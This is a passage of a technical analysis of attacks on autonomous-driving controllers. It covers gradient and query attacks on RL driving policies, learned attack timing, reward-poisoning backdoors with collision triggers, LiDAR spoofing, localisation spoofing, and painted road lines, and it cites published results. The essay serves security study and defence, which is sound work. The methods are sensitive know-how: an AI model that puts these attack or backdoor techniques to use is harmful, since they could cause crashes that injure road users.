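An offset of 0.9 metres puts the car over the line in a road lane, but on a 10-metre-wide track it would still leave 3.2 metres on that side.

Expressing the error as a fraction of the road's width, as TORCS does, narrows the difference between the track and the lane but doesn't remove it. The car takes up 51% of the lane and only 18% of the track, and heading errors don't shrink with the road. If He and colleagues' smaller error, 0.1 on both readings, is applied constantly to the controller above on a straight road, the heading part shifts the car by 1 metre in either place. The position part adds 50 centimetres on the track and 17.5 centimetres in the lane. The car on the track settles 1.5 metres off-centre with 2.6 metres to spare, while the car in the lane settles about 1.2 metres off-centre, with its side about 30 centimetres over the line.

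This example differs from the 2024 result, in which the errors varied and the driver wasn't a linear controller. But a policy that stays on a racing track under a given error might not stay in a lane under the same error.

### Speed, delay and what the model leaves out

In the bicycle model, speed doesn't affect the car's resting position on a straight road, but it does affect how soon the car gets there. With the values above, the car settles after about 25 metres, which takes just under two seconds at 50 km/h and less than one at 120 km/h. Engineers usually make a controller gentler at high speed, which would make the car settle more slowly. In bends, speed also affects the resting position. *Fair and Safe* (2025), which describes a controller for intersections, adds a correction for tyre slip that grows with $v^2\kappa$. Kumar and colleagues find that the correction also depends on tyre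 stiffness and on how passengers and cargo load the car, so if a controller is tuned for an empty car, the car can sit off-centre in a bend when it is full.

Speed matters even more when the error is in the steering angle. Ghalan and colleagues calculate that a constant steering error $\Delta u$ lasting for a time $T$ moves the car sideways by

$$y = \frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,\Delta u$$

One simulation used a Tesla Model 3 travelling at 32 km/h with 67 centimetres of margin. If a steering error lasted 1.85 seconds, an estimate based on one road, the car could absorb at most 0.84 degrees of error at the front wheels. The same formula gives a limit of 0.35 degrees at 50 km/h.

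Their work also supports the idea that persistent errors matter more than brief ones. They tested small steering networks, trained to copy an expert driver, in fog, at night and in low sun. When they judged each network by its worst single camera frame, they rejected some that drove well. The average steering error along the route correctly predicted every result on a simulated highway. On a second road, this test was too strict in two cases, failing a network that stayed in its lane.

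The car loses margin during any delay before it begins to correct its course. In a tenth of a second, the car in the lane loses 14 centimetres, more than a quarter of its margin, and the car on the track loses 33 centimetres, about a twelfth. Some of this delay is mechanical. Kumar and colleagues' model of a steering actuator implies a lag of about 40 milliseconds behind a slowly changing command. The interval between decisions can add much more. Ghalan and colleagues' controller made five decisions a second, and at that rate it would make one or two before the car in the lane reached the line. In bends whose curvature keeps changing, delayed steering is always slightly wrong for the road. *Nonholonomic dynamics and control of road vehicles* (2021) reports that this causes tracking errors in simulation and proposes using the curvature some way ahead of the car to compensate.

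The bicycle model leaves out tyre slip, weight transfer, banked roads and braking. Mammar and colleagues concluded from tests with a real car that a reliable lane-departure warning must account for the car's dynamics. The model also doesn't cover what happens after the car crosses the lane edge. Whether the crossing leads to a collision depends on whether there is a wide shoulder, a barrier or an oncoming lorry on the other side.

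The derivation's largest omission is probably that it doesn't model the learned policy itself. It assumes fixed values of $k_1$ and $k_2$, but a neural network may respond strongly to an error in one situation and hardly at all in another. A policy that receives camera or range-finder data about the road ahead may also have learned a form of feedforward, in which case it wouldn't run wide in bends.

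## How false readings change what the controller does

A learned policy can respond differently to the same error in different situations, so an attacker can search for the errors that affect it most and wait to use them until they would do the most harm.

### The attacker's decision problem

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, describe this situation formally as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the standard model of RL, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action.) At each step the attacker adds an error $\delta_t$ to the true state, and the policy chooses its action from the result. The car then moves from where it really is:

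$$a_t = \pi(s_t + \delta_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad \|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $p$ stands for the behaviour of the car and the road, which the attacker can't change. The ∞ means that ε limits the largest single error, so the attacker can falsify every reading at once, each by up to ε. The fixed error of 0.1 that He and colleagues added to heading and position is one δ allowed when ε is 0.1.

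An attacker who wants to lower the policy's return has to solve

$$\min_{\delta_0, \delta_1, \ldots} \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{with every } \|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

An attacker can sometimes lower a driving policy's return more by keeping the car still than by crashing it. Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, attacked a policy whose reward at each step was its speed as a fraction of the maximum, minus 1 for a collision. Ignoring discounting, a car that stays still for a 30-step run earns 0, while one that drives at full speed and crashes on the tenth step earns 9. Fan and colleagues therefore gave their attacker a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also trains its attacker specifically to cause collisions.

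If the policy no longer changes, the attacker faces an ordinary RL problem in which δ is the action and the damage is the reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that repeating one calculation until it converges gives the value of the worst possible attack on a fixed policy. An attacker can also train a second policy to approximate that attack. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) develops this approach.

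A controller that performs well without an attacker may perform badly under attack. In a three-state example from Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the policy that works best without an attacker gets no reward under attack, while a policy that acts at random still gets some because it ignores its observations.

### Searching for the worst error

Consider a toy driver that steers by

$$u = -(\theta + 0.5\,d)$$

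where θ is in radians, d runs from −1 to 1 across the track, both are positive to the left, and a positive $u$ steers left. The simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method, calculates how $u$ changes with each reading and moves every reading by the full ε in the harmful direction. To push the steering to the right, the attacker uses

$$\delta = -\varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_s u)$$

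The slopes of $u$ are −1 for heading and −0.5 for position, so both errors are +ε and the steering command falls by 1.5ε. He and colleagues used this same attack, applying one fixed error to both readings. Optimising the error would not make the attack stronger against a linear controller like this one. In a neural network, the slopes vary from state to state and can change sign, so a fixed error may be much weaker than the worst one.

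A rough calculation shows how small changes to many inputs can add up. Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, attacked a game-playing network that receives four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers in total. Suppose a steering network had the same inputs, and turning any one pixel from black to white moved the steering value by only 0.001. An attacker who changed every pixel by one brightness level out of 255, each in the harmful direction, would move the steering value by about 0.11. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move it by less than 0.001.

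Experiments show a similar gap between calculated and random errors. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested a simulated hopping robot that earned a reward of about 3,170 without an attack. Random errors reduced this to about 2,920, while a gradient attack with the same limit on error size reduced it to about 780.

Stronger gradient attacks take many small steps, recalculate the slopes after each one and keep the total error within the budget. One version uses the function $Q$, which estimates the return from each action:

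$$\hat{o}_{k+1} = \operatorname{clip}_\varepsilon\big(\hat{o}_k - \eta\, \nabla_{\hat{o}_k} Q(s, \pi(\hat{o}_k))\big)$$

Here $\hat{o}_k$ is the false observation after $k$ steps and η is the step size. The policy chooses an action based on the false observation, but $Q$ gives the value of that action in the true state $s$, where the car will carry it out. The search therefore looks for a false observation that makes the policy choose the worst available action for the car's true state.

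Gradient attacks require the policy's internals. An attacker without them can estimate the slopes by changing one input at a time and recording the output. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems* (2020), which concerns the power management of electric delivery vehicles, gives the formula

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s_i} \approx \frac{J(s + h e_i) - J(s - h e_i)}{2h}$$

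where $J$ is the quantity that the attacker wants to change, $h$ is a small test change and $e_i$ selects input number $i$. This takes two queries per input, so four for the toy driver but 56,448 for a network with 28,224 inputs, and the attacker has to repeat them at every control step. Changing all the inputs at once in random directions reduces the number of queries, at the cost of a rougher estimate.

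Query attacks have worked in TORCS, the simulator that He and colleagues used. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested several black-box attacks on the observations of a deep driving policy in TORCS, and all of them lowered its reward. Attacks that estimated gradients by querying the policy, or that targeted a trained imitation of it, worked better than gradient attacks transferred from a separately trained policy. So the near-zero success rate in 2024 does not apply to all false readings in TORCS.

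The attacker also has to finish the calculation before the car moves on. Tretschk and colleagues avoided a search at every step by training a second network to produce the errors. They needed access to the victim's internals to train this network, but afterwards each error took only one quick pass through it. In the game Pong, these errors made trained players aim for the middle fifth of the opponent's side instead of trying to win. Demontis and colleagues describe another option, calculating in advance a single error that works in many states. They also note that researchers have hardly studied whether attacks on driving policies can run in real time.

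### When a short menu of steering values absorbs the error

He and colleagues suggested that their driver resisted false readings because it had only five steering values. We can test that explanation with the toy driver by rounding $u$ to the nearest of 0.5, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.5. In this test, the car is to the right of centre and heading further right, with θ = −0.15 and d = −0.25.

| | Accurate readings | Error of +0.1 on both | Error of +0.3 on both |
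|---|---|---|---|
| Heading θ received | −0.15 | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| Position d received | −0.25 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| Command before rounding | 0.275 | 0.125 | −0.175 |
| Steering value chosen | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

When the driver rounds its steering command, the smaller error doesn't change the steering. The unrounded command loses more than half its strength, but at 0.125 it is still a slightly stronger correction than the rounded 0.1, so rounding doesn't make the car any safer here. The larger error makes the driver steer away from the centre whether or not it rounds.

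Rounding can also magnify an error. If θ is −0.2 instead of −0.15, the accurate command is 0.325, which the driver rounds to the hard correction, 0.5. An error of 0.1 lowers the command to 0.175, which rounds to 0.1, so the steering falls by 0.4 instead of 0.15. If commands are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the same error leaves 45% of the choices unchanged, but the steering falls by 0.15 on average, just as it would without rounding.

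Given these figures, rounding is a weak explanation for the 2024 result. While the trigger was active, the smaller error could not have reversed the steering with or without rounding. The larger error lowers the toy driver's command by 0.45, which reverses even the rounded steering whenever the accurate command is below 0.4. Rounding alone therefore can't explain why the larger error also failed.

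A Q-learning driver picks the action with the highest score instead of rounding a command. Its choice $a^*$ in state $s$ is safe from every error within the budget if

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \Big[ Q(s+\delta, a^*) - \max_{a \ne a^*} Q(s+\delta, a) \Big] > 0$$

In words, $a^*$ must keep the highest score whatever the attacker does. If this holds in every state the car can reach, the attack has no effect.

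It's hard to guarantee much if the condition fails anywhere. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that the loss in return is at most α times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities. They measure that change from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and

$$\alpha = 2\left(1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right) \max |r|$$

With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but no attack can reduce the total discounted reward by more than 200 times the largest reward. The bound is therefore informative only if the action probabilities change by less than about 1%. For a policy that always takes the highest-scoring action, the change is either 0 or 1, so the theorem is useful only if no choice ever changes, in which case it guarantees that nothing is lost.

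Deep networks that choose among a few actions can fail completely. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a deep Q-network to play Pong, and it won every game by the maximum score, 21 to 0. When they changed each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255, it lost every game 21 to 0. They could not certify even one of its choices as safe from errors of that size. The network probably gave its possible actions similar scores, and an attacker could alter thousands of inputs to change which action scored highest.

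*Zeroth-Order Optimization Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Changing Algorithms*, by Zhang, Azad and colleagues, compared attacks on two policies driving on a simulated motorway. One policy chose between five manoeuvres, such as changing lane or accelerating, while the other set the steering and acceleration directly. The attack tested random changes, with up to 100 rounds of searching per control step. It cut the first policy's average reward by about 65%, from 311 to 108, and the second's by about 80%, from 233 to 45.

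The continuous policy lost more, but restricting the other policy to a fixed set of actions didn't prevent serious damage. The comparison isn't exact, because the attack pushed the continuous policy to accelerate and the other to turn right at full throttle. Zhang, Azad and colleagues don't report collision rates.

The attack by Zhang, Azad and colleagues is less of a black box than it appears, because it uses the policy's internal scores for each manoeuvre, which a car would not normally reveal. The scores are needed because most small test changes do not affect which manoeuvre the policy chooses, so an attacker who could observe only that choice would estimate a slope of zero.

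The errors may also have been large. Zhang, Azad and colleagues allowed a distortion of 0.2, which they call a 10% deviation. They scaled positions using a range of −100 to 100, so a distortion of 0.2 corresponds to 20 metres if the scaled values run from −1 to 1.

### Learning when to strike

An attacker has few opportunities during most of a drive. A false reading that may do nothing on an empty road may cause a crash just before a gap in oncoming traffic closes. Early attacks that waited for such moments used a formula to identify them. For example, the Critical Point attack in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* predicts the states that would follow each possible attack and strikes if the expected damage exceeds a threshold. Fan and colleagues object that someone has to design the damage measure and tune the threshold for each task.

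*Less is More* trains the attacker by RL instead. At each step, the attacker receives the driving policy's observation, the action the policy is about to take and the number of attacks left. It outputs whether to strike and which action to induce. If it strikes, a gradient method searches for a false observation that makes the policy take that action.

The test used the traffic simulator SUMO, with a car turning left across traffic at a junction without traffic lights. The policy controlled only acceleration and received the car's speed and direction, plus data on the six nearest vehicles. An attacker that had learned when to attack caused collisions in 88–98% of runs across four policies trained by different methods. It used an average of 2 to 3.5 attacks in runs of up to 30 steps. Attacking at every step gave similar collision rates, 79–100%, but took 17 to 23 attacks, so learning when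 to attack mainly reduced the number of attacks needed.

False readings were also nearly as effective as altered actions in this experiment. An attacker that could replace the acceleration command caused collisions in 94–100% of runs. The large gap between the two kinds of attack in the 2024 results is therefore not inherent.

Several details make the collision rates in *Less is More* hard to interpret. The paper gives no value for ε, so it is unclear how far the false readings were from the true ones. Fan and colleagues call the attack black-box, but the gradient methods they used require access to the policy's internals. Some of the policies drove poorly even without an attack. One crashed in 20% of runs in the main test, and another crashed in 32% in lighter traffic. Lighter traffic also lowered the attacker's success rate to 64–84%, presumably because there were fewer vehicles to hit.

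*Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025) addressed some of these problems. Without an attack, its policies crashed in at most 2% of runs. The attacker was limited to four attacks per run with ε = 0.05, and was tested on the same left turn and a merge from a slip road. It began by imitating recordings of earlier successful attacks, then relied on them less as it improved. It caused collisions in 56–83% of runs, depending on the policy and the task. Against one policy, using the recordings raised the collision rate in the left turn from 39% to 81%, but lowered it in the merge from 66% to 56%.

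The policies in *Less is More* and *Sharpening the Spear* didn't steer, so we can learn little from their collision rates about cars drifting out of their lanes. *STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) attacked policies that control both steering and throttle in CARLA, a 3D driving simulator. These policies received a camera image, the car's speed and points along the planned route.

Xiong and Chang's attacker replaced either the image or the numerical data with genuine data from ten steps earlier, rather than adding a small error. This doesn't fit the definition of a perturbation budget, because old and current data can differ greatly. It may also be harder to detect, since every reading was once correct. Xiong and Chang point out that systems usually match camera and sensor data by their timestamps without checking the content. An attacker who can falsify a timestamp could pass off old data as new.

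| Work | Task | Limit on the attacker | Average attacks per run | Collisions without attack | Collisions with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Less is More* | Left turn, acceleration only | ε not given | 2.0–3.4 | 0–20% | 88–98% |
| *Sharpening the Spear* | Left turn and merge, acceleration only | ε = 0.05, four attacks | 2.7–3.1 | 0–2% | 56–83% |
| *STA* | Town traffic, steering and throttle | Ten-step delay, 30 attacks in 50 steps | 24–26 | 3–7% | 18–36% |

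Timing mattered more when the attack delayed readings, so that the controller received old data. Against one of the policies, when one randomly chosen input was delayed at random moments, collisions occurred in 4% of runs, no worse than the 7% without an attack. Random delays to both inputs led to collisions in 12% of runs, and learned delays in 36%. The learned attacker still had to interfere at about half of all steps, far more often than in the SUMO tests.

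A policy that resisted one kind of false data didn't necessarily resist another. The policy that crashed in 36% of runs with old data crashed in 17% under a gradient attack with learned timing. A different policy crashed in 19% of runs with old data and 32% under the gradient attack. Xiong and Chang also tested a driver built on a vision-language model, a large network trained on images and text. Its collision rate stayed at 2% under the gradient attack but rose to 62% when it received old images.

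*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) takes earlier results of this kind as a sign that a few critical moments often account for most safety failures. That seems right for junctions and merges, where the danger lasts a few seconds. But the evidence is narrow, because all three works in the table used simulators and share an author, Xiaolin Chang of Beijing Jiaotong University. None tested a car alone in a bend, so they don't show whether well-timed false readings would have defeated the driver in the 2024 experiment.

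### Who could write to the observation

All these attacks require someone to be able to change the data between the sensors and the policy. Zhang, Azad and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker has already compromised the car without detection, and they don't discuss how.

There is some evidence that malware in a production car can change what a neural network receives and how the car responds. The Register (2019) reported that researchers had used malware on a Tesla's internal network to alter the images from a camera, which made the neural network that controls the wipers turn them on as if the windscreen were wet. Controlling the car's path would be much harder, because a single unchanging image was enough for the wipers, whereas an attack on steering would have to change the false images as the car moved.

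A car's design affects how much an attacker has to change. In a modular car, malware that reaches the right stage could overwrite two numbers, the heading error and the lateral deviation. In an end-to-end car, those numbers may not exist in the software, so the attacker would have to alter images, which takes more calculation.

Besides using malware, an attacker could falsify readings through a supplier whose software processes camera data. The supplier already has legitimate code between the sensor and the policy, so a dishonest employee there, or someone who broke into the supplier's systems, wouldn't need to break into each car. The malicious maintainer in the 2024 threat model has a similar advantage.

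For an attacker inside the software, ε represents the largest error the attacker thinks will escape notice, which is why Zhang, Azad and colleagues tried to keep their errors small. It is not a physical limit, since malware can report that the car is on the other side of the road. If the car doesn't check its readings against each other, the attacker can use errors much larger than 0.3, and a policy's resistance to small errors then offers little protection.

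### Backdoors planted during training

An insider involved in training can make the policy itself respond badly to a chosen trigger. In a typical backdoor attack, the insider adds the trigger to some of the training observations and changes the reward in those cases:

$$r' = \begin{cases} \text{a high reward} & \text{if the trigger is present and the policy takes the attacker's action} \\ r & \text{if the trigger is absent} \end{cases}$$

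During training, the policy learns that the attacker's action is best whenever the trigger appears, and to drive normally otherwise. Demontis and colleagues warn that such attacks are difficult to detect by watching the policy, because its ordinary behaviour barely changes. They cite one method that succeeded with only 10–20% of the training samples poisoned, although not on a driving task.

To change the controller's action, a false reading normally has to overcome the gap between the scores of the right action and the wrong one, which is the attacker's main difficulty when the error is small. An insider can remove this difficulty with a backdoor, by training the policy to score the wrong action higher when a trigger is present. The trigger can then be tiny.

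Some triggers require no false data. Demontis and colleagues list a backdoor for a driving controller that uses the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles as its trigger and can cause a traffic jam or a crash. In the crash version, the car accelerates into the vehicle in front when its own speed, that vehicle's speed and the gap between them match a particular combination. The driver in front can set off the attack by adjusting their speed, perhaps to make a fraudulent insurance claim.

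If a car following 10 metres behind another at the same speed suddenly accelerates at 3 m/s², and the car in front keeps a constant speed, they collide after about 2.6 seconds. The gap shrinks throughout that time, so the trigger has to cover every reading along the way. Otherwise the policy would return to normal and brake.

An insider could use an off-centre turn as a trigger in the same way. The trigger in He et al. is a condition on θ and d, both of which the policy may already receive. A policy trained to steer outwards under that condition would leave the road even though every reading was accurate, and the attacker wouldn't need access to the car during the drive.

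## Deceiving the car from outside

An attacker by the road can interfere with the car's sensors directly (sensor manipulation) or change the road and the objects on it so that working sensors report something misleading (scene manipulation). Neither requires breaking into the car, but both are much less precise than writing numbers into its software. In their simulator, He and colleagues could add exactly 0.1 or 0.3 to the heading error θ and the lateral deviation d at any moment. Doing the same with a laser or paint is much harder, and many attacks from outside don't affect θ or d at all.

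### How LiDAR measures distance

Many self-driving cars, including robotaxis, carry LiDAR (light detection and ranging). The sensor sends out short laser pulses in many directions and times each reflection. If a reflection arrives after a time $t$, the object is at a distance

$$r = \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. The division by two is there because the light travels out and back. A reflection from 30 metres away takes 200 nanoseconds. Each reflection gives one point, and software searches the resulting cloud of points for cars, people and walls.

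A basic lidar sensor registers any pulse of the right colour as a reflection of its own. If a pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds after the sensor fires, the sensor records a point 15 metres away, even if nothing is there. An attacker who sends many such pulses can make a whole object appear, which researchers call injection. The attacker must know where the sensor is scanning as each pulse arrives and must time the pulses precisely, since an error of 10 nanoseconds moves a point by 1.5 metres. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues explain in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* that newer sensors vary their timing at random, which defeats this kind of injection.

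A cruder attack hides an object by flooding the sensor with pulses stronger than the real reflections, which replaces the object's points with scattered noise. The attacker doesn't need to predict the scan. Some newer sensors make this harder by sending pulses in pairs with a varying gap and rejecting returns whose gap doesn't match. Manufacturers added these features to stop sensors from interfering with each other, so any protection against attackers is a side effect.

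### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

Earlier attacks on LiDAR had worked only on stationary sensors or at about walking pace. At the NDSS symposium in 2025, Sato and colleagues presented a test they had run on a private road. A person drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR sensor towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, while a roadside device tracked the sensor from up to 110 metres away. The researchers made four runs at each speed and measured how often detection software missed the pedestrian over the last 70 metres.

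The attack was tested on a sensor that doesn't check the gap between pulses, and a stronger form was tested on one that does. The table gives the share of measurements at 60 km/h in which the software missed the pedestrian, with and without the attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | No pulse check, attacked | No pulse check, no attack | Pulse check, attacked | Pulse check, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
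| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

The attack on the first sensor clearly worked. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs roughly 20 metres to brake to a stop, not counting reaction time. If the pedestrian had been in the lane and the software had detected them at 20 metres, a car at that speed that took 0.3 seconds to react would have hit them at about 30 km/h.

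A success rate of 96% is a little less impressive when the car gets several chances. At ten scans per second, the car makes about six scans between 30 and 20 metres. If each scan had an independent 4% chance of finding the pedestrian, the software would miss them in all six only 78% of the time. (The misses probably aren't independent, and a car may not brake for a single detection.)

With the second sensor, the software missed the pedestrian about half the time at 20 to 30 metres, with or without an attack. The attack therefore had no visible effect at the distance where braking had to begin, though it had a large effect further away. So the headline figure of at least 96% up to the braking distance applies to one sensor and one piece of detection software.

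A human was driving in the 60 km/h test, so it couldn't show how a self-driving car would respond. Sato and colleagues ran a separate test on a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware, a popular open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped seven metres before an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it at 5 km/h when attacked. In another run, at 15 km/h, they injected a false wall, and the vehicle stopped in front of it and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

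They consider the same crash very likely at higher speeds. That seems reasonable, although no single test combined a fast car with software in control. Neither test involved RL. The Autoware vehicle found obstacles by grouping nearby points, without a neural network, so the crash didn't depend on a learned policy. An RL driver relying on the same points would probably have hit the inflatable car too.

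### What a turn would change

Sato and colleagues assumed a straight, flat road and a sensor at a known height. On such a road, the car comes almost directly towards the attacker, so its bearing hardly changes until it is close. At 50 km/h, a car 50 metres away that will pass two metres from the device moves across the attacker's view at about 0.6 degrees per second.

In a bend the bearing changes much faster. For an attacker standing beside a circular bend of radius $R$, a car at speed $v$ moves across the view at

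$$\omega \approx \frac{v}{2R}$$

however far away it is. With a 50-metre radius and the same speed, that is 8 degrees per second. If the aim lags by a tenth of a second, the beam misses by about 70 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres, compared with 6 centimetres on the straight. A tracker that predicts the car's path would do better, but it would have to predict a curve.

Bends also shorten the line of sight. A wall or hedge five metres inside the car's path in that bend limits it to about 44 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in just over three seconds. A road that rises or falls adds a vertical movement that the device in the test couldn't follow.

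Sato and colleagues counter that cars drive fast mainly on straight, flat roads, and that following a slower car in two directions shouldn't be difficult. Gentle motorway curves are much easier for the attacker, since the bearing of a car travelling at 100 km/h in a bend with a radius of 500 metres changes by only 1.6 degrees per second. Tight turns are harder, and this test provides no evidence about them, although they are where an off-centre car has the least time to recover.

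Even a perfect version of the attack would leave θ and d unchanged. Hiding a pedestrian makes the car fail to stop, but it doesn't make the car drift out of the lane. To cause a drift, the attacker has to corrupt the car's estimate of where it is.

### Falsifying the car's position

A car can find its position and heading by aligning its LiDAR points with a stored map or with its own earlier scans. Software can then calculate d and θ from the lane's position on the map. If the alignment is wrong, d and θ can both be wrong.

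Some places make a wrong match much easier than others. Suppose flat surfaces surround the car, and let $\mathbf{n}_i$ be the direction that the surface at point $i$ faces. In a simplified two-dimensional version that ignores rotation, the matrix

$$H = \sum_i \mathbf{n}_i \mathbf{n}_i^{T}$$

measures how firmly the points hold the estimate in each direction. On a road between two long walls, every surface faces sideways. $H$ is then large across the road and zero along it, so the match fixes the car's sideways position but not how far along the road it is. A single building that faces the car may be all that fixes its forward position, and hiding that building with a laser would set the estimate loose.

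In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) used a fuller version of this matrix to score how vulnerable each place on a route is. In simulation, a removal attack from a random position caused an average error of 1.1 metres, while one from a position chosen with their method caused 14.1 metres. To choose the position this way, the attacker has to scan the route in advance and know that the car will take it, so the attack is better suited to a shuttle bus than to a private car.

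Nagata and colleagues also tested the attack on a real ground vehicle. Hiding points moved the estimated position by 4.2, 6.1 or 8.4 metres, depending on which of three common matching programs they used. Injecting points moved it by 2.8 to 4.8 metres. They didn't measure whether a vehicle steering by these estimates would have left its lane. The matching programs don't use RL, and the researchers assumed a vehicle that finds its position by LiDAR alone, without satellites or motion sensors.

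For an off-centre turn, the heading errors matter at least as much. In the most vulnerable places, the average simulated heading error was between 4 and 55 degrees, depending on the program and the attack. Elsewhere it was mostly below 5 degrees, but even a constant error of 2 degrees shifts the car by 35 centimetres under the linear controller with a $k_1/k_2$ of 10 metres. Nagata and colleagues don't report the errors without an attack, so some of the smaller ones may be the programs' ordinary inaccuracy.

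Adding other sensors weakens this kind of attack but doesn't stop it. In *WIP*, Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) attacked Autoware in a simulator, where it located the car by combining LiDAR matching with motion sensors and the car's measured speed. They slowly shifted false copies of walls and poles, and the car's estimated position shifted with them. The error reached up to 23 metres, and could still exceed 7 metres when the software combined the sensors. The error could also persist after the attack ended, because each new match starts from the previous estimate. Autoware isn't an RL driver, but the simulated car drove using the false estimate, and the results included lane departures, missed traffic signals and driving onto the pavement.

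This would be hard to do on a real street. In the scene with tall buildings, the false wall was 40 metres wide and 15 metres high. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that an attacker could instead move real boards or poles near the car, but they concede that this may be impractical.

The errors were mainly forwards and backwards. On a straight road, such an error leaves d and θ almost correct, but a bend turns it into a sideways error. If the software places the car seven metres behind its true position, the car starts to turn seven metres late. In a bend with a 50-metre radius, it is by then

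$$\frac{7^2}{2 \times 50} = 0.49 \text{ metres}$$

off-centre and heading 8 degrees towards the outside. If the estimate keeps the same error in the same compass direction, the car ends a right-angled turn a full seven metres to the side of its lane. An attack that looks harmless on the straight can therefore produce an off-centre turn at the next corner, unless the car also uses lane markings to correct itself.

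### Satellite signals and motion sensors

False satellite signals can also shift the position estimate. How much this affects d depends on how the car uses satellites. In the design that Tanaka and colleagues describe, satellites provide only a first guess, which LiDAR matching then refines, so the matching might remove an error of a few metres. Other systems blend satellite positions with the other sensors' data throughout the drive. FusionRipper, an attack from 2020, targets these systems when their other estimates are uncertain and they rely mostly on the satellite position. Its developers tested it on recorded sensor data and in simulation, against conventional fusion software rather than an RL driver.

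Interfering with the motion sensors would affect θ more directly. A gyroscope measures how fast a vehicle is rotating, and software adds up its readings to track the heading between corrections from other sensors. If the gyroscope reads one degree per second too high, the heading error grows by a degree every second until it is corrected. With ten corrections a second, the error would stay around a tenth of a degree, but with one a second it could reach a full degree.

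A false gyroscope reading changes a drone's controls at once, but the inconsistency doesn't show up in the position estimate until the slower satellite updates arrive, according to an abstract by Jongsoo Han and Seulbae Kim in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026). Han and Kim trained the attacker by RL, while the drones used standard autopilots. The attacker steered drones into a 10-metre-radius target zone more than 85% of the time, and the attack also worked on real drones. Han and Kim assumed that the attacker could bias the gyroscope. A car is probably a harder target, since it doesn't need a gyroscope to stay upright and its cameras may show the lane directly.

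### Lines painted on the road

An attacker who paints lines on the road doesn't need to track a moving car. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), Boloor, Garimella and colleagues placed black lines on roads in the CARLA simulator. The lines looked a bit like skid marks and would have confused few human drivers. The researchers tested them on two end-to-end controllers that steered from a camera image, one trained by RL and the other by copying human driving. Some patterns made both controllers leave their lane or crash, and the attacks succeeded more often against the RL controller.

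That difference shouldn't be attributed to RL, because the RL driver was also weaker than the imitation driver in unfamiliar conditions with no attack, and so may have had less skill to lose. Because of this weakness, Boloor and colleagues spent most of their effort on the imitation driver, and their detailed figures appear to come from it.

They let a search program try line patterns, run the simulator and use the results to choose the next pattern. This needs no knowledge of the network's internals, but it does need a copy of the driver to practise on. Their most effective search, which looked for the largest change in steering compared with a normal drive, gave these results over 600 runs in each situation:

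| Outcome | Left turn | Straight road | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | 0.2% | 22.7% | 0% |
| Entered the opposite lane | 99.8% | 77.3% | 100% |
| Left the road | 0% | 9.3% | 99.2% |
| Collided | 0% | 7.5% | 95.2% |

These percentages depend on how the search chose its patterns, so they don't measure the chance that a painted line causes a crash. The search tends to test patterns similar to ones that have already worked, so successful patterns are overrepresented in the sample. When the search's objective was instead to maximise steering in one direction, collisions in right turns fell from 95% to under 10%, with the same driver in the same situation.

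The ranking is more informative than the percentages. An earlier version of the work, *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, He and Gill, 2019), had already found right turns highly vulnerable and straight driving less so. After examining what the network responded to, Boloor and colleagues concluded that it partly treated the lines as a kerb or barrier of the kind it usually met in left turns, and so steered sharply left in the middle of a right turn. That sends the car towards the outside of the bend, the direction in which a drift is hardest to stop.

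On the straight, the car sometimes swerved and then recovered. Boloor and colleagues attribute the recovery to training, in which the imitation driver had started from randomly shifted positions. They also tried to send the car down the wrong road at a junction without causing any violation. They succeeded in about a quarter of attempts to make a turning car go straight on, but almost never got the car to make an unplanned left turn.

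The camera worked correctly throughout. An end-to-end driver may not calculate d or θ, but the lines had much the same effect as a large heading error, because the network steered for a road that wasn't there. A modular car that estimates d from lane markings could in principle make a similar mistake and pass on a false value.

### Objects beside the road

In *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked an RL-trained driver in a simple racing simulator. They put a rectangle on the ground beside the track and calculated a pattern for it that would make the car end up in a chosen place, such as off the road. The pattern stayed fixed while the car moved, so it had to work from a series of positions.

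They compared the calculated pattern with random ones and recorded the car's path each time:

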